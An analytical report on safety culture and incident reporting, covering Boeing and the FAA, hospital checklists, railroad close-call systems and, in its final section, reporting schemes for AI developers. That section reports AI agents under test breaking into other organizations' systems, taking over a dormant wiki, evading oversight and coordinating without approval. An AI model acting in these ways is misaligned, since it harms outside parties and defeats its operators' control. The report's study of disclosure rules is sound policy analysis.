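In the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, Congress directed the FAA to require an SMS from manufacturers, which led to the rule that takes effect for Boeing in May 2027. Congress also allowed larger fines for pressuring authorized representatives and ordered an expert review of companies that certify their own large airliners, which in practice meant Boeing.

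### The expert panel

The panel first met in March 2023 and published its report in February 2024. Its members included a psychologist from NASA's safety culture program and the manager of the FAA office that oversees Boeing. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of company documents and analyzed seven surveys by Boeing and two of its unions. It held more than 250 interviews, each at least an hour long, with people at Boeing and the FAA. The Boeing interviewees worked at six sites and included line workers, senior executives and one board member.

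The FAA panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations, most of them for Boeing. It reported that it had not found, in documents, surveys or interviews, "objective evidence of a foundational commitment to safety" of the kind Boeing described. The panel had put the burden of proof on the company, so it found only that Boeing had failed to demonstrate such a commitment, not that its managers did not care about safety.

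The panel could check Boeing's statements about safety against its executive pay. Product safety accounted for about 4 percent of the annual incentive award for 2022, and executives also had to complete SMS training to qualify for long-term awards. The small share of the bonus gave executives little financial reason to accept a delay for safety, though it does not prove that safety came last, since they have other reasons to avoid a crash.

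### Procedures that confused employees

Boeing's SMS, as documented, followed the ICAO and FAA frameworks, but many employees could not explain its purpose or their part in it. The manuals stated the duties of people with SMS jobs but only implied everyone else's, and Boeing kept changing them. When it revised its main SMS manual between 2022 and 2023, the only description of the changes was "Major Rewrite", so employees would have had to compare the two versions to find out what was different.

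Boeing had concentrated on assessing risks and, to some extent, on writing policy. It had done less to check whether its controls worked and to explain the SMS to staff. For example, it counted how many people had finished a training course but did not measure whether they had learned anything. The courses had improved, moving from academic material to realistic scenarios, and the panel praised a program that trained employees to explain the SMS to their own work groups.

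Boeing kept its older safety processes running alongside the SMS, as it had wanted to in 2009. Employees told the panel that the SMS was not supposed to disrupt the older processes. This made sense because replacing a working process can create new hazards. But it left staff with two sets of reports and measurements, and even the panel could not always tell them apart. Many employees doubted that the SMS would last.

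The most serious gap may have been that Boeing had detailed instructions for using its SMS on product safety decisions, but none for deciding which business decisions affected safety. An SMS applied only to the design of the MAX, for example, might never have covered the discount Boeing had promised Southwest.

Some of the confusion is less serious than it sounds. A worker can handle parts carefully without knowing the phrase "informed culture", and the panel found employees who could recognize elements of a safety culture in their daily work. The panel also didn't report how many employees understood each concept or compare Boeing with other manufacturers. Staff at any large company might do badly if quizzed on a corporate program.

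### Doubts about reporting

Boeing wanted employees to report concerns through Speak Up, but many distrusted its promise of anonymity and preferred to tell their manager. That can work well when the manager is receptive and able to fix the problem. But the panel could not confirm that Boeing systematically recorded and resolved these concerns, and they did not consistently reach the SMS. If five mechanics at different sites each told a supervisor about the same fault, Boeing might not notice the pattern.

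Filing a formal report had its own risks. Managers who decided on promotions, pay and discipline could also investigate reports, including some from their own part of the organization. Some employees said they hesitated to report for fear of retaliation. Those who did report often heard nothing about the outcome, much like the Washington tower controllers who never learned why managers had rejected their helicopter-route proposal.

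A joint committee like those airlines use under the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) would make it harder for a manager to suppress a report. Boeing had an ASAP agreement with the machinists' union and the FAA in Washington state, but not every site or employee group had one. The panel recommended extending it to all sites. It also recommended using investigators independent enough to reassure people who report, and requiring managers to record the concerns they hear informally.

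The panel did not establish how often retaliation happened. Its evidence is stronger on who may investigate whom, the arrangement that made people fear retaliation, because that is a fact about the organization rather than an impression from an interview.

### Control over representatives' pay

More than 1,000 Boeing employees worked on the FAA's behalf. The panel thought the 2021 restructuring had reduced the opportunities to interfere with them, but company managers could still influence their salaries and furlough ranking.

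An engineer with delegated authority might delay an aircraft by deciding that a test does not show compliance. If her company supervisor later sets her raise, she may reasonably wonder whether the delay will count against her, even if nobody has threatened her. Outsiders would find this kind of retaliation hard to prove, because the supervisor can give another reason for a small raise. Some representatives told the panel that their managers' behavior had changed after they raised concerns, or that they had received new assignments they did not ask for.

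The reorganization was also incomplete. Some engineering representatives had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Boeing's written procedures still described the previous structure. The panel asked for measurements of whether the reforms protected representatives, but Boeing provided none.

FAA employees described cases in which the agency's managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the representatives and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting either group.

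### The door plug

While the panel was interviewing staff, workers at Boeing's Renton factory were building a 737 MAX 9 for Alaska Airlines. The fuselage had arrived with badly installed rivets. To repair them, workers had to open a door plug, a panel about 29 inches wide and 59 inches high that fills an unused exit. Four bolts normally keep the plug from sliding upward out of its fittings.

The NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) reports that nobody documented the removal when workers opened the plug on September 18, 2023. Boeing's procedure required a record whenever parts were removed, so that somebody would check that they were reinstalled properly. The next day, none of the specialists who were supposed to close the plug was on duty, and the other workers who closed it left out all four bolts. Because there was no record,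 quality inspectors didn't know the work needed inspection.

The airline received the aircraft in October. The plug moved gradually upward during flights until January 5, 2024, when it came off at 14,830 feet, about six minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, and the other 169 people aboard were unhurt. AirlineGeeks' *NTSB Releases Final Report on Alaska Door Plug Blowout* notes that a single bolt would have prevented the plug from separating as it did.

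Boeing has no record of who removed or refitted the plug. In WBHM's *NTSB faults Boeing for lack of safety protocols*, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy calls the missing record "a single point of failure". MCAS had a similar weakness because it relied on one sensor. In both cases, Boeing had not allowed for an ordinary failure, which in the factory was a worker forgetting or misunderstanding paperwork.

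The NTSB found that Boeing had failed to give its staff the training, guidance and oversight they needed to follow the removal procedure consistently. It did not blame an individual worker. It also found that Boeing's voluntary SMS had not identified and controlled the risk. According to the NTSB, the system had been in place for only two years before Boeing built the aircraft and was still under development (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Boeing had made its pledge eight years earlier, and the FAA had accepted the system in 2020.

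The SMS's immaturity fairly explains some of its faults, but the removal problem was neither new nor obscure. The NTSB called the failures to follow the procedure "repetitive and systemic". A working SMS should have treated them as evidence that an important control was unreliable. Missing records are hard to count because nothing draws attention to them, but inspectors could have checked whether completed repairs that required a removal had a record of one.

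The FAA could have found the pattern too. It audited Boeing's manufacturing more than 50 times a year, but it lacked clear standards for what the audits should cover and routinely discarded inspection records after five years. An October 2024 audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general, summarized in AIN's *DOT IG* (2024), found that the FAA's oversight of Boeing's production problems was "not effective" and that the agency did not use data to choose where to look.

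The Alaska Airlines flight 1282 accident is better evidence about Boeing's control of its factory than about its employees' beliefs. AvGeekery reports that a long work stoppage at Boeing limited the NTSB's survey of safety culture, so it remained unclear whether pressure to keep the production line moving had contributed to the accident. The NTSB's case summary, *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*, lists 19 new recommendations. One is for the FAA to convene an independent panel to review the safety culture of Boeing's commercial division and to use the results to improve its SMS.

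### The 2025 fine

In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3,139,319 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024 (FAA, 2025). It had found hundreds of breaches of quality procedures at Boeing's Renton factory and at the Wichita factory of its supplier Spirit AeroSystems. Boeing had also presented two unairworthy aircraft for certification.

One violation closely matched the expert panel's concerns. An authorized representative had decided that a 737 MAX did not meet the applicable standards. Another Boeing employee, who had no delegated authority, pressed the representative to sign it off anyway so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. This happened after the restructuring meant to protect representatives, while the panel was either reviewing the company or finishing its report. One documented case cannot show how common such pressure was, but it shows that Boeing's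 new safeguards had not eliminated it.

Boeing said it was reviewing the penalty and, according to McGraw Hill's *FAA Seeks $3.1 Million in Fines from Boeing* (2025), pointed to the safety and quality plan it adopted in 2024 under FAA oversight. The FAA said it had used its maximum legal authority to set the amount. Even so, $3.1 million is about what Boeing would have lost on three aircraft under the Southwest discount. Limits on how many aircraft Boeing could build and whether it could certify them itself probably gave it a much stronger reason to change.

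### The return of certificate authority

Every new aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate before delivery. The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue these certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production faults. From late September 2025, it let Boeing issue them for some aircraft, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. On July 17, 2026, the FAA (2026) announced that Boeing could again issue them for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from July 20.

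The decision rested on eight months of results, in which Boeing and the FAA made comparable findings about production quality. Alternating weeks was a reasonable test, because the findings should have differed if Boeing's representatives had been passing aircraft that government inspectors would have rejected. But the FAA's announcement gives no counts, and the representatives presumably knew that the agency was comparing their work with its own.

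The test also covered only the last stage of production. The FAA was issuing all MAX certificates in 2023, so it must have certified the Alaska aircraft with its four bolts missing. Keeping government inspectors at the end of the line would have been poor protection against a similar mistake. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said the inspectors could now spend more time looking for problems earlier in production. Somebody might have noticed the open plug at that stage.

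That is a good argument for the change, provided that the inspectors do move to the earlier work. It is not evidence that Boeing's culture has improved, and the FAA said it would continue to assess both the culture and the SMS. The pressure on staff may also be growing. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the FAA raised its limit on MAX production from 38 aircraft a month to 47 by the summer of 2026. Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, had told a hearing in April 2025 that the company would not increase production without a stable system (Fortune, 2025).

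Missing records were still a problem in November 2026, when the FAA ordered inspections of some 787s because of missed production checks, as Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Orders 787 Inspections Over Missing Boeing Records*. UA.News' *FAA orders inspections of 60 Boeing 787s over fuel tank explosion risk* (2026) says the order covers 60 US-registered aircraft. Boeing either had not completed checks of the sealant inside their center fuel tanks or could not confirm that it had. Bad sealant could let a lightning strike ignite fuel vapor. Boeing had issued instructions for these inspections a year earlier. The FAA said the company already performed the checks on aircraft outside the order, so the gap reflects older production rather than the factory's work in late 2026.

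### Boeing's account and its critics

The FAA does not appear to have convened the independent culture panel by November 2026. The German trade article *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen* describes another audit that the inspector general has begun, but it examines how the FAA oversees Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers. In February 2026, NASA published an independent investigation of the troubled 2024 crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner spacecraft. NASASpaceFlight's *Boeing insists NASA criticism will reinforce efforts on Starliner* (2026) reports that NASA's administrator said the most troubling finding concerned decisions and leadership rather than hardware. The investigation reveals little about Boeing's airliner factories, because the administrator was also worried about NASA's own safety culture and Starliner belongs to a different part of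 Boeing.

Boeing told Zonebourse that customers, industry experts, politicians and its own employees could see that it had improved. In November 2026 its chief aerospace safety officer, Don Ruhmann, told a conference in Montreal that employees must feel heard, respected and above all protected if they are to keep raising concerns while production grows. According to the German article *Boeing-Sicherheitschef will Beschäftigte beim Melden von Bedenken schützen*, he also warned that leaders who rely only on dashboards and reports risk losing touch, because difficult information usually emerges first on the factory floor. His remarks are close to the expert panel's criticisms and show that he understands the problem, but they don't show whether factory employees now feel protected.

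Two former Boeing managers gave Zonebourse a different account. Merle Meyers, who worked at Boeing from 2008 to 2023, said he still hears from people who describe growing pressure on production, quality and engineering teams. He was particularly worried that the company does not track rejected parts properly and that these parts get mixed with good ones at three of its sites. Ed Pierson, who had warned Boeing about its factory before the Lion Air crash, thought the company's reforms were inadequate. Both men thought the FAA trusted Boeing too much.

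Each side has a reason to defend its account. Boeing needs the confidence of airlines and regulators, while Meyers and Pierson have publicly committed themselves to the view that the company is unsafe. Both men have also left Boeing, so they depend on what current employees tell them, and satisfied employees have less reason to contact them. OPB (2025) reports that in June 2025 Homendy credited Ortberg with many safety improvements but said more was necessary. Her judgment is more useful than either side's because the NTSB had just spent 17 months investigating the company.

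Boeing could settle part of the disagreement by repeating its 2016 survey of authorized representatives and publishing the results. Fewer reports of undue pressure would not prove that the aircraft were safer. Representatives who distrust the company might also not answer honestly, but an outside organization could reduce that problem by running the survey and keeping individual answers from Boeing, much as NASA keeps pilots' names from the FAA.

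## Hospitals and railways that copied aviation

Hospitals and railroads have copied aviation's crew training, checklists and confidential reporting. The effects of these practices are easier to study in hospitals than at airlines, because deaths after surgery are common enough to compare statistically.

### Team training in veterans' hospitals

The US Veterans Health Administration adapted crew resource management for its operating rooms. Each hospital prepared for about two months, then held a day of joint training for surgeons, anesthetists and nurses, followed by a year of quarterly coaching. Staff learned to challenge each other about risks and to use a checklist for briefings before each operation and debriefings after it.

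Neily, Mills and colleagues (2010), in *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality*, compared 74 hospitals that had joined the program with 34 that had not yet done so. They used records of 182,409 operations from 2006 to 2008 and adjusted the death rates for how sick the patients were:

| Hospitals | Deaths per 1,000 operations, start | Deaths per 1,000 operations, end | Fall in annual death rate |
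|---|---|---|---|
| 74 in the program | 17 | 14 | 18% |
| 34 not yet in it | 15 | 14 | 7% |

Among matched hospitals, the decline in mortality was about 50 percent greater in the trained group. That figure compares the two declines, so it does not mean that training halved deaths. *Dedicated teams to optimize quality and safety of surgery*, a systematic review, also reports that each additional quarter in the program was associated with 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations.

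This is better evidence than any airline has, because it includes a comparison group and counts deaths. But the hospitals were not assigned at random, and the trained ones started with a higher death rate. Both groups ended at 14, as one would expect if the worse hospitals had drifted back toward the average. The link with time in the program counts against that explanation, though hospitals that spent longer in it also had more time to make other improvements.

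Two other studies in the same review are less encouraging. At one institution, surgical mortality fell from 2.7 to 1 percent within nine months of team training but rose to 1.5 percent a year later. In a trial that randomly assigned whole hospitals, deaths fell in both the trained and untrained groups, with no significant difference between them. The review attributes this to flawed methods, including that staff and assessors knew who had received the training, but that knowledge would more often exaggerate a benefit than hide one. Imprecision is a more likely explanation, since the result was compatible with anything from a 62 percent greater improvement in the trained group to a considerably worse outcome.

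### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items and makes the team pause three times: before anesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. Some items are technical, such as confirming the site of the operation. Others, such as having everyone introduce themselves by name, are meant to make it easier to speak up.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of the checklist in eight hospitals around the world. The death rate fell from 1.5 percent of 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced to 0.8 percent of 3,955 afterward, and major complications fell from 11 to 7 percent. The study had no comparison group, and staff knew that researchers were watching them. The share of patients who received all six basic safety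 measures tracked in the study rose only from 34 to 57 percent, which seems a modest change to have nearly halved the death rate.

Ontario then pushed almost all its hospitals to use a checklist and made them report publicly how often they did. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before adoption and the three months after. Deaths within 30 days fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, a relative drop of 8.5 percent that was not statistically significant. The complication rate hardly changed.

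People have offered several explanations for the difference:

- Ontario's hospitals may have adopted the checklist only on paper. They reported almost universal use, but the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape argued in an accompanying editorial that many teams had probably not really used it. A nurse can tick every box while the surgeon talks to somebody else.
- They may have had less room to improve. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation*, which reports almost 30 percent lower odds of death after a Chilean hospital adopted the checklist, suggests that it helps most where standards are not yet high. Ontario's death rate before the checklist was already lower than that of the eight hospitals after it, although the mix of patients and operations was different.
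- The Ontario study may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. With about 109,000 operations before and 106,000 after, it had roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a 14 percent fall in deaths, but only about a 40 percent chance of detecting a fall of 8.5 percent.

The Ontario study would almost certainly have detected a 47 percent reduction in deaths, so limited statistical power cannot explain why it didn't find one. But the first trial was also imprecise. It recorded only about 56 deaths before the checklist and 32 after it, so the true reduction could plausibly have been anywhere from 17 to 65 percent. Ontario's result is compatible with anything from a 20 percent fall to a 3 percent rise. A reduction of 17 to 20 percent would just fit both studies.

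South Carolina tried to keep surgical checklists from becoming a paper exercise. *Structured implementation of surgical safety checklists to facilitate teamwork and behavior change*, by Berry, Edmondson and colleagues, describes a voluntary twelve-part program in which each hospital formed a team of clinicians and executives to lead the work. In 2017 the same group reported that the death rate after inpatient surgery fell from 3.38 to 2.84 percent at the 14 hospitals that finished the program, while it rose from 3.50 to 3.71 percent at the state's other 44 hospitals. This supports the idea that how a checklist is introduced matters, but hospitals able to finish the program may have been improving anyway.

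Later studies have not settled the size of the effect. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* reports a 62 percent reduction in deaths. It cites an Australian study that found a 23 percent reduction and an Italian study that found 27 percent fewer deaths within 90 days but no difference within 30. A review of 25 studies states its conclusion in its title, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*. Most of this research compares patients treated before and after a checklist was adopted, or patients whose teams followed the checklist with those whose teams did not. The second comparison can mislead because teams may skip steps in an emergency, when patients are already more likely to die.

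### Incident reports in hospitals

Health services also copied aviation's incident reporting. England and Wales set up a national system in 2003, 27 years after NASA started its aviation system. According to *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations*, the health system had collected over 4 million reports when NASA's held about 1.25 million. The same commentary reports a lack of evidence that care had become any safer.

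Carl Macrae, a psychologist who has studied airline safety teams, argues in *The problem with incident reporting* that health care copied the wrong part of aviation's reporting system. In his account, reformers hoped for a system like the airlines', where finding a faulty wire in one aircraft leads airlines everywhere to check theirs. Airlines can do this because they employ people to investigate reports and get something changed. A report is only a brief and often inaccurate prompt for that work. Hospitals built the forms, databases and categories but didn't have enough investigators. He compares the result to the 47 filing cabinets of old investigations that British Airways had in 1989.

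Patient falls, for example, made up about a fifth of the 1.7 million reports Macrae cites from the national system. A hospital learns very little from another report of an ordinary fall, and it could count falls more accurately in other ways. Many reports of the same kind of event suggest that staff are willing to report but that the organization is not learning. Macrae would rather have hospitals ask for reports of specific kinds of events, investigate the important ones in depth, and hold managers to account for improvements instead of the number of incidents. He also objects to systems that send reports to the reporter's own boss, who may filter out bad news or use it for discipline. At airlines, he says, reports usually go to an independent safety team that answers to the board.

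This picture somewhat flatters aviation, given how little the FAA did with years of reports about helicopters near Washington, but it is still a good account of what a reporting system needs. *Opportunities for incident reporting*, a reply by researchers who had analyzed more than 50,000 reports from general practice, agrees that collecting more reports is not a worthwhile aim in itself but argues that careful analysis can find lessons in existing ones. That is compatible with Macrae's view, since such analysis needs the staff he says hospitals lack.

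*Duties of Candour in Healthcare* says that reviews have consistently found little evidence that incident reporting systems made patients safer. *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* finds that punishment, workload and the lack of any response deter staff from reporting. *Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians* describes doctors' lack of involvement as a critical limit on the quality of reports. Since 2017 England has also had an independent body that investigates serious patient-safety incidents. Macrae supported the idea as an adviser to the parliamentary committee that recommended it. *Duties of Candour* says the claim that such investigations will improve safety is untested.

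### Close calls on American railroads

US railroads had an unusually strong culture of blame. Under a 1908 law, an injured worker receives compensation only if the railroad was negligent, so each side gains by blaming the other. In 2003 the Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates rail safety, began planning a Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) modeled on aviation's. The first pilot program started in 2007.

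The system combines NASA's confidentiality with a local committee like the ones airlines use. Suppose a train engineer runs through a misaligned switch and damages it. He reports it to NASA, which handles the report much like a pilot's but also sends the anonymous account to a peer review team at his railroad. The team includes workers, managers and usually a federal inspector. It keeps asking why the event happened until it reaches a cause it can address, then proposes a fix. Senior managers on a separate support team decide on anything that needs money or another department's help. The engineer is protected from discipline if the event meets the terms of the railroad's agreement, which exclude injuries, releases of hazardous material and willful lawbreaking.

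*Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) followed four railroad pilot sites for five years each. Derailments fell by 20 to 41 percent at three of them, though not all the declines were statistically significant. Injuries fell at one site and disciplinary hearings at two, and workers' views of the safety culture improved at all four. The evaluators chose suitable measures for each site after looking at several kinds of data, and at one site they counted the improvement during periods when workers used the system heavily. These choices make a favorable result easier to find. The regulator also paid for the study and employed one of its authors.

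In the next evaluation, *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System*, Multer, Safar and colleagues (2024) found lower accident rates at member railroads in some cases, but not consistently over time, and could not rule out other causes. CBS News' *Railroad companies fail to join safety program after toxic Ohio derailment* cites the regulator's better-known finding that accidents per million train miles fell by about 20 percent at railroads after they joined, against 3 percent at the others. The evaluation's mixed results suggest that this comparison overstates the program's effect. Members are also mostly passenger lines and small railroads, which differ from the big freight carriers in many ways besides their reporting system.

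### The carriers that stayed out

Two of the four pilot sites belonged to large freight railroads, Union Pacific and Canadian Pacific, but by 2019 no dedicated freight railroad took part. In March 2023, a month after a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed and caught fire in East Palestine, Ohio, all the largest freight railroads promised to join. Norfolk Southern agreed to a trial in January 2024. The program then covered about 32,000 rail workers, according to Fortune (2024), while the other big freight carriers employed more than 100,000. Insurance Journal reports that only about 1,000 Norfolk Southern employees at three locations could take part. BNSF also began a trial.

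PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reports that none of the largest railroads had fully joined the program by September 2025. A working group of railroads, unions and officials had collapsed that March. The railroads argued that the program was slow and no better than their own hotlines, and that it would let repeat offenders escape discipline. Unions answered that workers avoid company hotlines because they fear retribution.

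The complaint about slowness is fair. Multer and colleagues found that NASA took 30 to 90 days to pass on a report, partly because it held each one for at least 30 days to protect the reporter's identity. NASA has since created a faster channel for urgent hazards. The claim that company hotlines work as well is harder to assess because the carriers have not published comparable evaluations and all of them declined to be interviewed for the CBS story.

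### What separated success from failure

Workers have to believe that the protection is real, and a written promise may not be enough to convince them. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) describes a trial at an unnamed large freight railroad. Managers supported the trial, but many employees did not trust the promise of confidentiality, and their reports often lacked detail. The company had planned a 12-month trial, about as long as its earlier safety initiatives had lasted before it dropped them. It later extended the trial to about 18 months.

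Some railroads disciplined workers who reported events that they wrongly thought the program covered. In 2016, an Amtrak train struck a backhoe near Chester, Pennsylvania, killing two workers. Rail unions at Amtrak had temporarily withdrawn from the program during a dispute over contracts and a new zero-tolerance policy. Investigators found more than two dozen unsafe conditions. The NTSB said that such a program could have prevented the accident, which is plausible but impossible to verify.

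The design also has to suit the workplace. On a very small railroad, managers can guess who wrote a report from the time of day and the job described, so the regulator has tested review teams made up of outsiders. At a big carrier, a fix made at one site may not reach the others. In the 2026 trial, each of three terminals had its own review team, which understood local conditions well. One team found that outdated terminology was causing a hazard and corrected it. Its members thought other terminals probably had the same problem but did not propose the change there.

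Someone needs time to analyze the reports. Most review-team members on the railroads do this on top of their regular jobs, and many struggle with vague reports. New York's Metro-North hired a full-time manager for the program. When the review team already knows who was involved in an event, it can invite that person to a confidential interview led by union members. These interviews have turned one-sentence reports into full analyses. Metro-North says incidents have fallen significantly at the three stations where they were most common. The evaluators chose Metro-North as an example of good practice, so its results do not show what a typical railroad would gain from hiring such a manager.

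Finally, the people who analyze reports need the authority to change the work, or quick access to someone who has it. The railroads' review teams could put up a sign or rewrite a notice, but expensive fixes depended on senior managers, who sometimes delayed or refused them. Of 232 corrective actions the railroads listed, 44 percent were administrative changes such as new procedures or training, and 27 percent were signs, job aids and other communications. Only 16 percent changed equipment or physical design. A clearer notice is enough for some hazards, but it still relies on the next worker's memory and attention, which may be what failed the first time. Only one railroad in the evaluation formally tracked whether its fixes worked.

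The evidence for these four conditions comes mostly from interviews and comparisons of a few organizations, so it cannot show how much each contributes. The conditions can also conflict. For example, the evaluators suggested exploring aviation's ASAP model, in which reports go straight to the employer. A railroad could then question the worker and act within days, but workers would have to trust the railroad with their names.

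## Incident reporting among AI developers

AI incident reporting schemes mostly ask companies to report on themselves, whereas airline and railroad workers mostly report what they did or saw. At an AI company, the managers who decide whether to disclose an incident also have to answer for its consequences. Several schemes emerged in 2026, after AI agents under test got into other organizations' computer systems. In the best-known case, in July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. California and the EU already had reporting laws by then, but most of the later schemes are voluntary.

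### The SAFE draft

Days after the Hugging Face attack came to light, Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, which now has more than 100 members. On August 4 the alliance published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members wrote the draft.

According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would have to report an incident if an AI system gets into someone else's system without authorization, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorized. They would also report certain near misses. A company could not excuse itself by explaining that the agent believed it was in a simulation. The draft sets out four steps:

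- As soon as possible, the member tells the organizations affected. Cybersecurity Dive adds that customers should hear of a credible data exposure within 72 hours.
- Within four business days, it sends SAFE a confidential initial report.
- Within 30 days, it publishes a preliminary factual report, where security, legal and investigative limits allow.
- Within 90 days, it gives an update on what it has fixed.

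SAFE would look for failures that recur across reports and recommend controls for them. The Linux Foundation, which now runs the alliance, says the exchange might also publish reusable tests and detection rules.

Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, told Axios that SAFE was modeled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). He also compared an agent's harness, the software that runs it and can monitor everything it does, to a flight recorder. This mixes up two parts of aviation safety. NASA's analysts work from what people report to them and refer accidents to the authorities. Accident investigators use data from flight recorders, and airlines use it for their own monitoring. SAFE would try to do both jobs, but a company willing to describe a near miss to an exchange may not want the same exchange to examine its logs after a serious breach.

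The draft has no formal safe harbor, a legal promise to limit or rule out using a voluntary report against whoever files it. The alliance expects companies to take part anyway because cybersecurity firms already share information about threats. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been very little pushback. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have the most to disclose, but Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reports that they were still outside the alliance in October. Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, said hundreds of other companies were waiting for approval, but conceded that market pressure would always make some members ask whether sharing was in their interest.

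SAFE was still a request for comments in early September, according to *AI security has to be built in the open*, on the Open Secure AI Alliance's website. The four absent companies have another channel in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which they all belong. The forum's exchange is one of the topics in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. The slides distinguish information sharing, a continuing exchange meant for collective learning, from incident reporting, a formal notice to a government authority. ASRS and SAFE are mainly for sharing, while the laws in California and Europe require formal notice.

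### Reporting duties in law

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires frontier AI developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most of the definition requires severe harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

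State officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet this threshold, according to GovAI. A law that excludes an attack by a developer's own agents on another company will miss most of the events developers could learn from before anyone dies. The state could add a second, less urgent category for near misses and still keep reports of minor glitches from overwhelming its staff, as the threshold does now.

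The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident. GovAI objects that the rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. The AI Office might therefore learn about a weakness that other developers also have without those developers being told.

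New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) welcome the law but argue that it has gaps. Its coverage depends partly on how much computing power went into training a model, which indicates little about how much freedom an agent has or what tools it can use. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download cannot see what happens afterward, so Matias and Zhang want the companies that deploy models to report incidents too. They also argue that the law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and that nobody has yet set standards for what an incident report should contain.

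### OpenAI's disclosure system

On September 16, OpenAI published six reports of misbehavior by its models and a framework for disclosing more. Its researchers report their findings to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The framework covers unauthorized actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* notes that an incident qualifies even if it caused no harm and is not part of a wider pattern. OpenAI may also publish a report before fixing the problem, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*.

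These criteria are much broader than California's, and the reports come from individual researchers, as ASRS reports come from individual pilots. But the researchers report to leaders of the company whose work is in question. Macrae criticized hospital systems for a similar arrangement, because a boss can filter out bad news.

OpenAI's earlier conduct shows why it matters who decides what to disclose. In the spring, its agents took over a dormant German wiki. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI officials knew but chose not to disclose it, and the public learned of it from Reuters in September. OpenAI then said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behavior it had already reported. Similarity to an earlier report is a poor reason to withhold a new one. NASA alerted the FAA to the unsafe altitude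 near Las Vegas after a second pilot had reported the same problem. The wiki episode would probably qualify for disclosure under the new criteria, though OpenAI would still make that decision. The company says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators.

### The federal practices

In October the White House's new task force on advanced AI said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. A few days later it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, in charge of designing a disclosure process, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026).

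On October 16, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarizes the new definitions. A "control incident" occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on the task or the measures that preserve human oversight. A "control near miss" stops short of this but creates an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of it.

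The federal definition distinguishes incidents from near misses by whether control was lost, whereas aviation distinguishes them by whether harm occurred. An agent that breaks out of its test environment has therefore caused an incident even if it harms nobody. If the last safeguard stops it, the attempt may be a near miss. This definition suits AI because a loss of control is worth studying whether or not anyone gets hurt, but it doesn't specify how close to escaping an agent must come for the event to count as a near miss. Developers can run hundreds of thousands of tests, and if they report every blocked connection, the few worrying cases could be lost among them, much as reports of ordinary falls filled the hospital databases. If each developer picks its own threshold, nobody will be able to compare their numbers. The FAA similarly lacked a standard measure of a close call near Washington.

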